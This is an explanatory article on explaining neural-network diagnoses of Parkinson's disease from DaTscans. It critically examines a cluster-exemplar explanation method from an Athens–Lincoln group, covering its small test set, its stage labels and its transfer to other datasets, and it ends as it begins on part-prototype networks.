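# Explaining neural-network diagnoses of Parkinson's disease from brain scans: what clinicians can act on

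## How Parkinson's disease is imaged, and what a network's explanation is

In Parkinson's disease, the nerve cells that carry dopamine from the midbrain to the striatum gradually die. The striatum, a structure deep in each half of the brain, helps to start and scale movement. As it loses dopamine, patients become slow and stiff, and many develop a tremor at rest. Drugs that replace or imitate dopamine relieve the symptoms, but nothing yet cures the disease. Doctors diagnose it mainly by examining the patient. When the examination leaves them unsure, they can order a DaTscan, a nuclear scan that shows how much of the dopamine supply remains.

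Neural networks, which are programs that learn to classify images from labelled examples, match expert readers on these scans in many published tests. But a network returns only a number, so a doctor who disagrees with it has no reasoning to check. Researchers in explainable AI try to address this by showing something alongside the answer, such as a similar scan or a map of the regions that influenced it. Whether that helps the doctor decide what to do is a separate question from whether the network is accurate, and answering it requires knowing what the scan can show.

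### Why doctors order a scan

NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, tells doctors to diagnose Parkinson's disease clinically, against written criteria, and to review the diagnosis every 6 to 12 months. The reviews are there because initial diagnoses are often wrong. *Mining imaging and clinical data with machine learning approaches* (Zhang, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which non-experts misdiagnosed 26.2% of cases and experts between 16% and 20%. Early disease is harder to diagnose. In another study Zhang cites, which compared diagnoses with autopsy findings, doctors were right about only 53% of patients who responded to medication and had been ill for less than five years, compared with more than 85% of responders who had been ill for longer.

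Parkinsonism, the cluster of slowness, stiffness, tremor and unsteadiness, can occur without any loss of dopamine cells, for example when it is drug-induced or psychogenic. Essential tremor, a common disorder in which the hands shake mainly during movement, can look much the same in some patients. The distinction matters because patients whose dopamine cells are intact do not benefit from dopamine-replacing drugs, with one rare exception, and have a considerably better outlook (Suwijn, van Boheemen and colleagues, 2015, *The diagnostic accuracy of dopamine transporter SPECT imaging*). NICE therefore advises specialists to consider a DaTscan when they cannot tell essential tremor from parkinsonism by clinical examination. According to Zhang, the result changes the diagnosis in about one patient in three.

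### Making and reading a DaTscan

The tracer is ioflupane, a molecule that carries radioactive iodine-123 and binds to the dopamine transporter. The transporter is a protein on the endings, or terminals, of dopamine cells, and it pumps released dopamine back inside. When there are fewer terminals, there is less transporter, so less tracer binds.

GE HealthCare's *DaTscan Prescribing Information*, the manufacturer's US label, describes the procedure. The patient takes iodine to protect the thyroid, then at least an hour later receives 111 to 185 megabecquerels of tracer into a vein. Three to six hours after the injection, when the contrast between the striatum and the rest of the brain has settled, a gamma camera circles the head and records the radiation from at least 120 angles. A computer turns the recordings into cross-sectional images. This technique, called single-photon emission computed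 tomography (SPECT), produces blurry images with a resolution of 8 to 10 millimetres.

On a normal slice, the two striata look like mirror-image commas. The head of each comma is the caudate nucleus and the tail is the putamen. In Parkinson's disease the rear of the putamen usually fades first, on the side of the brain opposite the worse-affected side of the body, so the comma loses its tail and becomes a dot. *Dopaminergic Radiopharmaceutical Imaging in Parkinsonian Syndromes* (Jalloul, Uritu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern to the disease, which depletes dopamine most in the part of the putamen that serves movement and spares the caudate until later. GE HealthCare counts three patterns as abnormal: a comma beside a dot, two dots, and two dots of which at least one is very faint. The reader is supposed to judge shape and brightness alone, without considering the patient's symptoms.

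A putamen can also look faded for reasons unrelated to dying cells. *EANM practice guideline/SNMMI procedure standard for dopaminergic imaging in Parkinsonian syndromes 1.0* (Morbelli, Esposito and colleagues, 2020), the joint guideline of the European and American nuclear medicine societies, lists the common causes. Cocaine, amphetamines, methylphenidate and the antidepressant bupropion all compete with the tracer for the transporter. A tilted head can make one side look weaker than the other. A small stroke in the striatum tends to leave a punched-out hole in the image, but one just beside the striatum can cause a diffuse reduction that mimics early Parkinson's disease. Any of these could mislead a network as easily as a person, perhaps more easily, since a person may know which drugs the patient takes.

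### The striatal binding ratio

Readers can back up their eyes with a measurement. The striatal binding ratio compares the tracer in the striatum, or in one part of it, with the tracer in a reference region that has little or no transporter, usually the cerebellum or the occipital cortex at the back of the brain:

striatal binding ratio = (mean counts in striatum − mean counts in reference region) ÷ mean counts in reference region

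In an invented example, the putamen averages 90 counts per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) and the occipital cortex averages 30, so the ratio is (90 − 30) ÷ 30 = 2.0. A patient with 48 counts in the putamen and the same background has a ratio of 0.6. Dividing by the background keeps the ratio from changing with the injected dose. If the dose in the first case were halved, the counts would drop to roughly 45 and 15, but the ratio would still be 2.0.

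Even after division, the result depends on the camera, the reconstruction software and the exact placement of the regions, so Morbelli and colleagues recognise no universal cut-off between normal and abnormal. Ideally, each hospital builds its own reference from healthy people. The signal also falls by about 5.5% to 6% per decade in normal ageing, so a healthy value of 2.0 at age 50 would be about 1.8 at 70. The ratio of putamen to caudate depends less on the equipment and is more sensitive in borderline cases. Some studies have found that such measurements improve diagnosis, but the European Medicines Agency accepts them only as a supplement to visual reading.

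### What the scan leaves open

A DaTscan detects the loss of dopamine terminals, and Parkinson's disease is only one cause of that loss. Multiple system atrophy, progressive supranuclear palsy and corticobasal degeneration, together known as atypical parkinsonism, also cause it, as does dementia with Lewy bodies. The atypical disorders often affect the two sides more evenly than Parkinson's disease does, or reach the caudate sooner, although corticobasal degeneration can be markedly lopsided. But Morbelli and colleagues judge that the scan patterns overlap too much to separate the diseases in an individual patient. Jalloul and colleagues, reviewing evidence up to June 2026, agree that an abnormal scan cannot establish the cause, but find that a normal one can direct the investigation towards conditions in which no cells are dying.

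Some networks label DaTscans "Parkinson's" or "not Parkinson's", although the image shows little more than whether tracer uptake is reduced or normal. A network trained only on Parkinson's patients and healthy volunteers will very likely label a patient with multiple system atrophy "Parkinson's", and no explanation drawn from the same image can correct that.

In early Parkinson's disease, tracer uptake tracks the severity of movement symptoms. Later it reaches a floor, and the patient can keep getting worse while the scan barely changes, so the scan does not measure how far the disease has advanced. Groups of patients followed for several years show a decline in uptake, which makes the measurement interesting for drug trials, but GE HealthCare states that the scan's effectiveness for monitoring progression has not been established.

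NICE tells doctors not to use structural MRI to diagnose Parkinson's disease, though they may consider it when they suspect another parkinsonian syndrome. *Machine learning models for diagnosis and prognosis of Parkinson's disease* (2023), a review of brain-imaging research, describes MRI and CT as ways to rule out conditions that resemble the disease. Morbelli and colleagues also require anyone reading a DaTscan to review any earlier CT or MRI, because those scans would show a small stroke. Specialised MRI sequences and MRI classifiers for Parkinson's disease itself exist, but they rely on much fainter signs.

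### Which answer counts as right

Every accuracy figure for a network depends on a reference standard, the answer against which someone scored it. Three are in common use.

Pathology, the examination of brain tissue after death, is the most authoritative way to check a diagnosis but the least practical, because an autopsy may come decades after the diagnosis. Suwijn and colleagues searched the literature up to 2013 for studies that checked dopamine transporter scans against either pathology or a second scan at least two years later. Of the eight they found, only two, with 20 patients in total, used pathology, and the other six used a second scan. A second scan can show a deficit that was not yet visible on the first, but it can't reveal an error that appears in both scans.

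The usual compromise is clinical follow-up, in which specialists watch the patient for months or years and then settle on a diagnosis. This diagnosis agrees with pathology in 65% to 94% of patients, according to Suwijn and colleagues, and is more accurate the longer the patient has had symptoms. In one of the two main trials behind GE HealthCare's label, a panel of specialists diagnosed 99 patients with early signs, using up to 36 months of follow-up, and three readers judged the scans without clinical information. The readers called the scan abnormal in 77% to 79% of the patients whom the panel diagnosed with a degenerative syndrome, and normal in 96% of the rest. In the other trial, most patients had well-established disease and the standard was the investigators' own diagnosis at the outset. There, readers called the scan abnormal in 92% to 97% of the patients diagnosed with a degenerative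 syndrome. Both trials used the same tracer, but the harder patients and different standard in the first moved the result by some 15 percentage points.

The easiest standard to obtain is an expert's reading of the scan. It is popular for training networks because a hospital archive can supply thousands of scans without any follow-up. *Explainable AI to improve acceptance of convolutional neural networks* (Nazari, Kluge and colleagues, 2021) used 1,306 DaTscans from a Hamburg hospital, and most of the patients had no clinical follow-up. Two readers, each with more than ten years' experience, classified every scan twice. They disagreed on 31 scans and settled those in a joint session. The researchers excluded ten scans whose odd patterns probably came from strokes or other structural damage, although a doctor might want a second opinion on scans like these. The network agreed with the readers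 on 95.8% of the 288 scans held back for testing.

That figure measures agreement with two readers in Hamburg, not how often the patients had a degenerative disease. A network that copied one of the readers perfectly would score 100% against that reader and still miss more than a fifth of the early cases, because the reader missed them. If a network happened to be right where the readers were wrong, the scoring would count that as an error. Nazari and colleagues report borderline uptake in two scans that their network had supposedly misclassified as reduced, and they concede that the network may have been right and the label wrong.

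### From scan to score

The network in Hamburg is convolutional, a standard design for images. Its input is the scan as a block of numbers, one per voxel. The first layer slides small filters, each three voxels wide in every direction, across the block, and each filter produces a new block with high values wherever the local pattern matches it. Three more such layers each work on the previous layer's output, so later filters respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Two further layers reduce the result to 32 numbers and then to 16. These 16 numbers are a latent vector, a summary of the scan from which the network computes its answer.

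Durand de Gevigney, Nicastro and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fusion and Transfer Learning for the Detection of Degenerative Parkinsonisms*, use a newer design, a vision transformer. They crop the scan to a box of 64 × 64 × 32 voxels around the striatum, 131,072 numbers in all. The transformer cuts the box into patches, weighs the patches against one another and returns a latent vector of 128 numbers. (Their full system merges this with the patient's age and binding ratios, but an image-only version stops here.) The final step is simple enough to write down. The network multiplies each of the 128 numbers *z* by a fixed weight *w* and adds the results, plus a constant *b*, to get a single score:

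*s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂₈*z*₁₂₈ + *b*

It then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)). A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. The output looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 88 out of 100 scans with a score of 2 are abnormal.

Scans with similar latent vectors get similar scores, so it makes sense to look for the stored scan whose vector is closest to that of a new scan. None of the vector's 128 numbers has a predefined meaning. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the labels, and the network can come to rely on any feature that improves the fit, such as a weaker signal in the putamen or the image grain of a particular camera. Researchers call reliance on a feature like camera grain a shortcut. The score alone does not show which of the two features produced it.

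### Kinds of explanation

A network's diagnosis can be explained in several ways. A similar-case explanation shows the doctor a stored scan that the network treats as similar to the new one, ideally one that experts have annotated. A prototype-part network compares parts of the new scan with parts it learned in training and computes its answer from the similarities, which also serve as the explanation. A relevance map is a coloured overlay that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. A contrastive explanation shows what would have to change in the scan to change the answer, such as how much brighter the left putamen would need to be for the network to classify the scan as normal.

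Nazari and colleagues give the usual reason for wanting such explanations, which is that doctors need to verify that a classification is plausible and will not accept networks in the clinic otherwise. However, an explanation can make doctors more willing to accept a network without helping them verify its classifications.

### Trust, reliance and the test of usefulness

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how much the system's output changes the user's decisions. A neurologist may say she distrusts the software and still change her reading whenever its output differs from hers. Her reliance is appropriate when she follows the system where it is better than her own judgement and ignores it where it is worse. Overtrust is trusting the system more than its accuracy warrants, and over-reliance is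 the resulting behaviour. An explanation that makes a doctor more confident in the system's answer therefore helps only if the answer is right.

An explanation should be judged by whether it tends to look different when the network is wrong. Suppose the network misclassifies 40 of 1,000 scans, and the explanation looks odd for 28 of those 40 and for 96 of the 960 correct ones. A doctor who sees an odd explanation then faces a 23% chance of error (28 out of 124), up from 4% before she saw it, while an ordinary-looking one lowers the chance to about 1.4%. Now suppose the explanation looks odd for only 4 of the wrong answers and for the same number of right ones, 96. The chance of error is then 4% whether the explanation looks odd or ordinary, so it doesn't help her judge this patient's diagnosis, however sensible it looks.

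An explanation is actionable if it points to a next step, and with a DaTscan there are only a handful. The doctor can accept the result. She can read the scan again, as she should if the network's answer seems to rest on something outside the striatum. If the putamen is borderline, she can measure the binding ratio and compare it with values from healthy people of the same age. If the patient moved or was taking bupropion, she can repeat the scan. If the uptake is plainly reduced but the symptoms do not fit Parkinson's disease, she can refer the patient to a movement disorder specialist, since another look at the same image will not show which degenerative disease it is.

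## Justifying a diagnosis by the most similar annotated scan

Computer scientists at the National Technical University of Athens and the University of Lincoln worked with neurologists at the Georgios Gennimatas General Hospital in Athens on a system that justifies its Parkinson's diagnoses with similar scans annotated by experts.

In *Deep Transparent Prediction through Latent Representation Analysis*, Kollias, Bouas and colleagues (2020) describe a system that shows each patient's DaTscan beside the stored DaTscan it used as a match, so that the doctor and the patient can "decide by themselves whether to trust, or not, the suggested decision". The doctor has a reason to accept the classification if the two scans look alike and the notes on the stored one are sensible, and a reason to reject it if the putamen is bright in one scan and missing in the other. She needs no knowledge of neural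 networks to see such a mismatch.

Kollia, Stafylopatis and Kollias (2019), in *Predicting Parkinson's Disease using Latent Information extracted from Deep Neural Networks*, call the match "a transparent way for diagnosis of the subject's Parkinson's stage", because the experts' notes include the stage of the disease, while the network's output is only yes or no. The system can also take its diagnosis directly from the matched scan's label. The match is then the actual basis for the diagnosis, whereas a relevance map only estimates afterwards which regions influenced a diagnosis.

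### From 66,176 inputs to five exemplars

*Deep neural architectures for prediction in healthcare* (Kollias, Tagaris and colleagues, 2017) was the group's first account of the method, and describes the network and its training. Each input is four two-dimensional images: a colour image of one DaTscan slice and three neighbouring MRI slices. Three MRI slices are included so that the network can capture the volume of the caudate and of the lentiform nucleus (the putamen and a smaller structure on its inner side).

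Two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on millions of ordinary colour pictures, process the images, one for the MRI slices and one for the DaTscan. A layer of 1,500 units combines their outputs. Two recurrent layers of 128 units each follow, which process sequences by passing information from each step to the next. The group mostly left the ResNet layers as they were and trained the layers on top. The second recurrent layer produces the latent vector, which has 128 numbers per input, but only about 20 were noticeably different from zero.

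With the network trained, the researchers collected the latent vectors of all the training inputs and sorted them into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It looks for the division into *k* clusters that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ Σ ‖*r* − *μ*ⱼ‖²

The inner sum runs over every latent vector *r* in cluster *j*, the outer one over the *k* clusters, and *μ*ⱼ is the mean of cluster *j*. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, so the sum is small when vectors lie close to the mean of their own cluster. The program starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. The final centres, called centroids, depend somewhat on the starting points. Wingate, Kollia and colleagues (2019) clustered the same kind of vectors again in *A Unified Deep Learning Approach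 for Prediction of Parkinson's Disease* and got centroids very similar, but not identical, to the earlier ones.

The group used five clusters because that number gave the best results. Two contained non-patients and three contained patients, with only five of the 66,176 training inputs in a cluster of the wrong class. Medical experts then examined and annotated the images corresponding to each centroid. To classify a new patient, the system computes the latent vector of the patient's input, finds the nearest centroid and returns that centroid's label and exemplar.

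Suppose, as an invented example, that each vector has two numbers instead of 128, with the non-patient centroid at (1, 1) and the patient centroid at (5, 2). A new scan at (4, 3) is 3.6 units from the non-patient centroid and 1.4 from the patient centroid, so the system classifies it as "patient". A scan at (20, 3) is 19.1 units from the non-patient centroid and 15.0 from the patient centroid. It is unlike anything in the training data, but the system still classifies it as "patient" and shows the same exemplar, because it uses the nearest centroid however far away that is.

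The table combines the experts' notes, as reported by Kollia and colleagues, with the figures for each cluster. The distances come from Kollias and colleagues (2017), and the last two columns show the number of test inputs the system assigned to each exemplar.

| Experts' note on the exemplar | Share of training inputs | Largest distance of a training input from the centroid | Test inputs from two non-patients | Test inputs from four patients |
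|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-patient, typical | 4.3% | 0.01 | 54 | 7 |
| Non-patient, with findings that seem pathological | 38.4% | 0.02 | 488 | 14 |
| Patient, between stage 1 and stage 2 | 27.6% | 1.565 | 0 | 378 |
| Patient, stage 2 | 2.3% | 0.158 | 0 | 51 |
| Patient, stage 3 | 27.4% | 0.14 | 0 | 138 |

### An accuracy of 98% on six people

The dataset covers 78 people, 55 with Parkinson's disease and 23 without, and contains 925 DaTscan images and 41,528 MRI images. (Wingate and colleagues give the same numbers of images but 75 people, 50 with the disease and 25 without.) For the test, the group kept the images of six people, four patients and two non-patients, out of training. Combining their MRI slices with their DaTscans produced 1,130 test inputs, of which the network classified 1,109 (98%) correctly.

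Those 1,130 inputs all come from scans of the same six people. If each person's classification is decided by a majority of their inputs, the system classified all six correctly. The exact 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 54% to 100%. A network that is right for only 54% of people would still get all six right about once in 40 tries. For the two non-patients alone, the interval starts at about 16%.

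Even within those limits, the 98% probably overstates the network's accuracy. In 2017 the group tried four sizes for the layer that combines the MRI and the DaTscan, and reported accuracies of 91%, 96%, 98% and 97% on the test data. The published network is the one that scored highest on the same six people, so some of its lead may be luck. Wingate and colleagues write that they used ten-fold cross-validation, in which every person takes a turn in the test set, in all their experiments, but the results they print for the Athens data are for the same six people.

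The 66,176 training inputs come from only 63 people, because the group kept 15 of the 78 people for validation and testing. The group produced this many inputs by recombining scans. According to the University of Lincoln's *Data*, the web page that describes the dataset, the researchers combined MRI triplets with "each one of the DaT Scans in each category", but in the test set they combined images only within one person. This wording suggests that many training inputs pair one patient's MRI with another patient's DaTscan. Such pairs would be harmless if the network used only the DaTscan, which carried most of the information, but the network could not learn from them how the two kinds of image relate within one brain. An exemplar could also consist of an MRI and a DaTscan from two different people, so a doctor using it would not be comparing her patient with any one real person.

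### "Non Patient 1"

The test included two non-patients, labelled "Non Patient 1" and "Non Patient 2" in the results. The system correctly classified all 442 of Non Patient 1's inputs. It matched 44 to the typical non-patient and the other 398 to the exemplar that the experts annotated as a non-patient with seemingly pathological findings.

Kollias and colleagues described that exemplar in 2017. The lentiform nucleus appears completely gone, but the tracer has not spread through the rest of the brain, which they took as a hint that the main structures are intact. On a DaTscan, losing the lentiform nucleus turns the comma into a dot, which is abnormal under GE HealthCare's reading rules. The doctor therefore receives a diagnosis of no Parkinson's disease, justified by a scan that she was trained to call abnormal.

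She can only go back to her patient's own scan. If it shows two clear commas, she can call it normal and ignore the exemplar as a poor match. If the tails are missing there too, the match is good, but the reassuring label is hard to accept. She would want to measure the binding ratio, rule out the harmless causes of a faded putamen and perhaps refer the patient to a specialist. In both cases her decision depends on her own reading of the scan, which she could have done without the exemplar.

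It would also help her to know why the person in the exemplar counted as a non-patient. The group's 2017 paper calls this person healthy in one place but elsewhere describes all the non-patients as having unnamed "Parkinson-related syndromes". If the person had multiple system atrophy, for example, the scan would look pathological because the brain was losing its dopamine cells, even though the label "not Parkinson's" was correct. Her next step would be different if the person were healthy with an odd-looking scan, or were a patient whom the hospital had misdiagnosed. The note doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and the group's papers don't describe how the hospital reached its diagnoses or how long it followed the patients.

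About 90% of the non-patient inputs, in both training and test data, belong to this cluster, so doctors would see an unsettling exemplar with most correct non-patient results and would soon ignore it. This weakens a possible defence of such exemplars, that they are useful because they make the doctor look again.

### Does the exemplar look different when the answer is wrong?

In the test, the network made 21 errors, all on inputs from patients that it classified as non-patient. These inputs came from three of the four patients. In each case the nearest centroid was also non-patient, so the exemplar's label matched the network's wrong answer. This is expected because the output and the distances are computed from the same 128 numbers.

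The system's error rate was higher when it showed the typical non-patient exemplar than when it showed the odd-looking one. As the table shows, it used the typical exemplar for 61 inputs, of which 7 (11%) were errors, and the odd-looking one for 502, of which 14 (3%) were errors. These percentages come from so few people that they are weak evidence about other patients, but they give a doctor no reason to trust a "not Parkinson's" answer more when the exemplar looks normal.

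The distance to the centroid did much better, and it is the group's best evidence. In the 2017 version, the system accepts a classification only if the new vector lies close enough to a centroid, and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. The researchers set the limit at the largest distance between any training input and the centroid of its own cluster. All 21 misclassified inputs lay beyond this limit, and the system accepted all 622 inputs from the three people it had classified without error.

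The three patients with errors also had 487 correctly classified inputs, and the researchers do not report how many of those lay beyond the limit. The usefulness of the warning depends on that number. If none did, the distance perfectly separated correct from incorrect classifications in this test. If 200 did, only about 10% of warnings (21 out of 221) would be for actual errors, still well above the overall error rate of 2%.

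The limit is also much stricter for the two non-patient clusters (0.01 or 0.02) than for the early-Parkinson's cluster (1.565). A patient wrongly assigned to a non-patient cluster is therefore easy to notice, but a non-patient wrongly assigned to the early-Parkinson's cluster could lie far from its centroid and still pass. The test contained no error of the second kind, so nobody knows whether the warning would catch one. Such an error could lead a doctor to tell a patient with essential tremor that he has Parkinson's disease.

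In 2020, Kollias and colleagues described what the doctor would see, mentioning the two DaTscans but not the distance. Judging by the group's own figures, the distance would have been more informative than the scans.

### What the experts' notes rest on

A centroid is an average of latent vectors, and in general no patient's scan produces exactly that vector. The images shown as exemplars must therefore be substitutes, presumably the training inputs nearest to each centroid, though the researchers do not explain how they chose them. The substitution makes little difference in the two non-patient clusters, because every input lies close to the centroid. The early-Parkinson's cluster is far more spread out, so a new scan can belong to it and still look rather unlike its exemplar.

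With only five exemplars, the system also can't be very specific. More than a quarter of the training inputs share the early-Parkinson's exemplar. A doctor who uses the system will keep seeing the same five scans and will learn from them only which of five groups each patient is in. The advantage is that experts can annotate all five scans in an afternoon.

The stage is the most doubtful part of the notes. Stages of Parkinson's disease describe the patient's condition, from no symptoms to being bedridden, and Kollias and colleagues listed the stage among the clinical data in 2017. They described the three patient exemplars as showing three stages of "DaT loss", which describes the scan, but the later papers present the same exemplars as stages of Parkinson's disease. A scan cannot establish the stage, because scans stop changing much while patients continue to get worse. A doctor can determine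 it better by asking the patient to stand up and walk.

The test results show how unstable the assigned stages are. "Patient 3" contributed 204 inputs. The system matched 145 of them to the exemplar between stages 1 and 2, 18 to stage 2, 38 to stage 3 and 3 to the typical non-patient. The stage displayed for this patient would therefore have depended on which slices went into the network.

At least one comment on the images also seems to be mistaken. In the stage 3 exemplar, much of the brain outside the striatum looks bright. The 2017 paper says this is because the diseased structures can no longer contain the tracer, which has spread through the brain. But ioflupane is held in the striatum by binding to transporters, not by being contained there. The background probably looks brighter because software commonly scales the colours to the brightest point in the image, and that point is dimmer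 when the striatum fades. A doctor who trusted the paper's explanation would misunderstand what the scan measures.

The papers mention "medical experts" but not how many there were. Wingate and colleagues thank Dr Georgios Tagaris and his department for annotating the scans. Tagaris is a neurologist at the Athens hospital and a co-author of the 2017 paper. The group doesn't report whether two experts working separately would have written the same notes, or whether the annotators already knew which cluster was which. Even Nazari and colleagues' two readers, who only had to choose between normal and reduced, disagreed on some scans. The group also hasn't reported testing its initial claim that doctors can use the matched scan to decide when to trust the system. There are studies of clinicians using other example-based explanations, but none of these papers includes one.

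The strongest defence of the method is that the clusters line up in an order experts could recognise, from a typical normal scan to severe loss, even though the researchers trained the network with only two labels, patient and non-patient. This order suggests that the network learned how much signal is missing as well as whether any is, which a plain yes or no would have hidden from the doctor. Two thirds of the training inputs fall into the two clusters nearest the border between patient and non-patient, where Kollia and colleagues say doctors need the most help.

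This is a fair point, but weaker than it looks. K-means always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, and someone can always sort five scans by how faded they are. It is also unsurprising that the clusters hardly mix patients with non-patients, because the network classified 99.97% of the training inputs correctly and the clustering used the same numbers the network used to classify them. The clusters might also partly reflect individual people. The typical non-patient cluster holds 2,822 inputs, which could come from just a few people after so much recombination, and the group does not report how many people each cluster contains.

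Both doubts could be settled. The dataset includes clinical records, and academics can get access on request, according to the page *parkinsons dataset*. Someone could check whether the people in the "stage 3" cluster had reached stage 3 when they were scanned. Someone could also give experts unlabelled scans from all five clusters and see whether they sort them the same way. In 2017 the group wrote that it was already comparing the clusters with the clinical data, but the papers from 2019 and 2020 do not report a result.

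### Keeping the notes valid at another hospital

Hospitals use different cameras and software, so a network usually needs more training before it works on a new hospital's scans. That training changes the weights and therefore the latent vectors, so an expert's note on an old centroid may no longer describe the scans near it. The network may also become less accurate on the first hospital's scans, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

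Kollia and colleagues tried to prevent this by retraining the network to classify both the new inputs and the inputs behind the five exemplars correctly, while changing its weights as little as possible. They moved three of the six test subjects into the training data and tested on the other three. Accuracy rose from 98.44% to 98.91%, or three more correct inputs out of 642, all from one patient. The method can therefore add data without reducing accuracy, at least when the new data come from the same hospital.

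Wingate and colleagues ran the larger trial on 1,481 DaTscans from 609 people in the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), a public research dataset. These scans were in greyscale, whereas the Athens scans were in colour. This time the team left the Athens network unchanged, passed the PPMI images through it, and trained a second, smaller network on the resulting 128-number vectors. The second network was 99.76% accurate, compared with 96% to 97% for networks they trained directly on the PPMI images.

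The researchers report 7,700 inputs in total, but their training, validation and test sets (6,656, 1,584 and 2,028) add up to 10,268. Wingate and colleagues explain all but 28 of the extra inputs. There were fewer non-patients than patients, so the researchers added slightly noisy copies of the non-patients' inputs until they had a balanced set of 10,240. The test set therefore probably contains copies too. The researchers kept each person's data in only one of the three sets, so the network was not trained on anyone in the test set. But if a scan is easy to classify, so is a noisy copy of it, and counting the copy adds no evidence of the network's accuracy.

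The PPMI data are also easier to classify than a clinic's. PPMI has a separate group of 64 people who seemed to have Parkinson's disease but whose DaTscans show no loss of dopamine. The 609 people in the study very likely came from the two main groups, which total 619 (423 patients and 196 controls). If so, the study left out the people whose scans conflict with their clinical diagnosis, for whom an explanation would matter most. Other methods that Wingate and colleagues list, several of them much simpler, had also reached 95% to 98% on PPMI.

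Clustering the second network's vectors gave five new centroids, three for non-patients and two for patients. The researchers merged these with the five from Athens into one set of ten. The Athens centroids had 128 numbers each and the new ones had 32, so the researchers compressed the Athens centroids to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Accuracy on the Athens data was almost unchanged with the compressed vectors, at 97.92%.

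The compressed Athens vectors have as many coordinates as the PPMI vectors, but corresponding coordinates measure different things, so it is unclear what the distance between an Athens vector and a PPMI vector means. The researchers report that accuracy on each dataset stayed exactly the same after the merger, but this could mean that Athens scans kept matching Athens exemplars and PPMI scans kept matching PPMI ones. They do not report whether any scan matched an exemplar from the other dataset, as scans from a third hospital would have to.

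### Hospitals that have only MRI

Many hospitals have an MRI scanner but cannot make DaTscans. When trained on the Athens MRI slices alone, the network classified only 70.6% of the test inputs correctly. Kollia and colleagues tried to improve the MRI-only network by using the five centroids from the network trained on both MRI and DaTscans as its targets.

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The new loss combines two parts:

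*E* = *η* *E*₁ + (1 − *η*) *E*₂

*E*₁ is the ordinary part, the average squared difference between the network's output and the correct label. *E*₂ is the addition. For *n* training inputs and *k* centroids it is

*E*₂ = (1 ÷ *kn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ − [1 − *f*(*G*ᵢⱼ)])²

*G*ᵢⱼ is the squared distance from centroid *i* to the latent vector of input *j*. The function *f*, called softmax, turns the five distances for an input into five positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest for the most distant centroid. Subtracting each from 1 reverses the order, so the nearest centroid gets the highest value. The target *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for the other four. Reducing *E*₂ pulls each vector towards its nearest centroid and away from the rest. The weight *η* sets the balance and is 0.5 in the published result.

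The researchers say that a vector should move towards a centroid of its own category, but the formula as printed picks the nearest centroid regardless of the centroid's label. If a non-patient's vector starts out closest to a patient centroid, *E*₂ pulls it towards that centroid and only *E*₁ counteracts this.

With the added term, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 81.1%. The table gives the number of correct inputs for each person.

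| Person | Inputs | Correct with DaTscan and MRI | Correct with MRI alone | Correct with MRI and the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non Patient 1 | 442 | 442 | 255 | 323 |
| Non Patient 2 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 54 |
| Patient 1 | 120 | 110 | 104 | 107 |
| Patient 2 | 184 | 176 | 178 | 179 |
| Patient 3 | 204 | 201 | 175 | 182 |
| Patient 4 | 80 | 80 | 68 | 71 |

Of the 118 additional correct inputs, 104 belong to the two non-patients. The MRI network had leaned towards answering "patient", which the researchers attribute to the larger number of patient inputs in its training data. The added term partly corrected this bias. A majority vote over each person's inputs now classifies all six people correctly. The only person whose result changed is Non Patient 2, who went from 18 correct inputs out of 100 to 54. (Wingate and colleagues print 25.5% for the first figure, but their counts give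 18%.) The researchers tried several values of *η* but report only one, without saying how they chose it. With only two non-patients in the test, it is hard to tell whether the improvement is real or due to a lucky choice of *η*.

The explanation degrades more than the accuracy does. Of Non Patient 2's 100 inputs, the improved system matches 41 to the odd-looking non-patient, 25 to early Parkinson's disease, 18 to stage 2, 13 to the typical non-patient and 3 to stage 3. The exemplar a doctor sees would therefore depend on which three slices she submitted. She also has no DaTscan of her patient to compare with the exemplar's, so she can compare only the MRI slices, which show signs of the disease faintly at best. She might easily mistake the dopamine loss in the exemplar's DaTscan for a finding about her own patient.

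### Showing real cases instead of averages

In 2020, Kollias and colleagues also applied the same steps to chest CT scans to detect COVID-19. They reported an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for an earlier version of the same network. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. They had also added a layer to the network, so the clustering may not explain the improvement. *Transparent Adaptation in Deep Medical Image Diagnosis* (Kollias and colleagues, 2021) presented the Parkinson's and COVID-19 work as one method for adapting a network to new datasets.

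Other researchers retrieve individual cases instead of averaging them. *REMEMBER* (2025), a system for diagnosing dementia from brain images, stores a vector for every reference case. It compares a new patient's vector with each of these by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and returns the few most similar cases with their clinical labels and short descriptions of the abnormality. A doctor would then see several cases instead of the single exemplar that the Athens system shows, and if their diagnoses differed, she would know that the new case is uncertain. The stored cases could also include what happened to the patients later. For a DaTscan, learning that a similar patient turned out to have multiple system atrophy two years later would be more useful than seeing a stage, although a match alone could not settle the diagnosis.

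Annotating every case takes much more work than annotating five, and *REMEMBER* avoids some of that work. The paper describes its references as expert-annotated but calls their text "pseudo text annotations", which suggests that experts did not write all of it. A match can still be based on a shortcut such as camera grain, and the doctor would then see two scans that do look alike.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of explanations that use real examples, cites user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. But in the Athens test, each of the 21 wrong answers would also have come with an exemplar and an expert's note that the person did not have Parkinson's disease.

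## Networks that decide by comparing parts of a scan with learned examples

An exemplar from the Athens system shows the doctor which group of training scans her patient's scan belongs with, but not which features determined the grouping. Part-prototype networks compare patches of the scan with learned examples, score each match, and add up the scores to produce a diagnosis.

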